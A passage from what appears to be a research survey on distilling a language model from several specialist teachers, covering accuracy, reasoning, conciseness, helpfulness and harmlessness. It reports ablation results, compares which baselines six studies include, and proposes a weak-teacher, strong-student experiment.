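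Combining only two specialists, one for correct and well-reasoned answers and one for conciseness, produced a clearer result. The student kept 102.9% of the gain in accuracy, 103.3% of the gain in reasoning quality and 46.9% of the gain in conciseness. The reasoning specialist alone had 39.2% of the conciseness gain, so distillation added 7.7 points with no apparent loss of accuracy or reasoning quality. Choosing randomly between the two specialists could not match this, because any use of the conciseness specialist lowers accuracy. The average across the three measures was 84.4% in this run, 81.2% and 95.1% in two further training runs, and 79.7% for the reasoning specialist.

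Jang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. With four specialists, assigning teachers at random made the student less accurate than the starting model, so having several teachers was not enough to improve accuracy. Choosing teachers by priority but leaving their advice unchanged kept 54.0% of the accuracy gain, about the same as the best alternative. Also removing the conflicting advice raised this to 90.6%. With two specialists, this last step rarely applied and made little difference.

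For an assistant, harmlessness would come first. A response that fails a safety check would go to the harmlessness specialist, and a safe but unhelpful one to the helpfulness specialist. This routing needs a reliable safety threshold, the same requirement that makes switching between reward scores difficult. If the safety scorer rejected too many responses, nearly all of them would go to the harmlessness specialist, and the student would learn little about being helpful.

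### Which comparison is missing

The table shows which of the three comparisons from the first section each experiment includes: (a) each specialist alone, (b) one joint teacher and (c) a random choice between specialists.

| Study | Teachers weaker than the student? | Goals | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Only for harmlessness | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Harmlessness scores only | No | No |
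| Liu and Alahi | Yes | Classes of images | No | Yes | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Yes | Correct answers | One weak model alone | Not applicable | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | Yes | Helpfulness and harmlessness, separately | No | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Mathematics, code, instructions | Yes | No | Calculable |
| Jang and colleagues | No | Qualities of mathematical answers | Yes | No | Calculable |

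Neither study of helpfulness and harmlessness makes comparison (b), between a strong student trained on a weak joint teacher and one trained on two weak specialists. Comparisons (a) and (c) cannot be made from these studies either, because neither reports results on both goals for the same student. Huang and colleagues compared small specialised reward models with a joint one, but they used them to steer a frozen language model, not to train a student.

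Lyu and colleagues' setup could fill the gap with a few changes. An experimenter could train separate 7-billion-parameter teachers on helpful data, harmless data and a pool of both, use each teacher to train its own 70-billion-parameter student, and score every student on both helpfulness and harmlessness.
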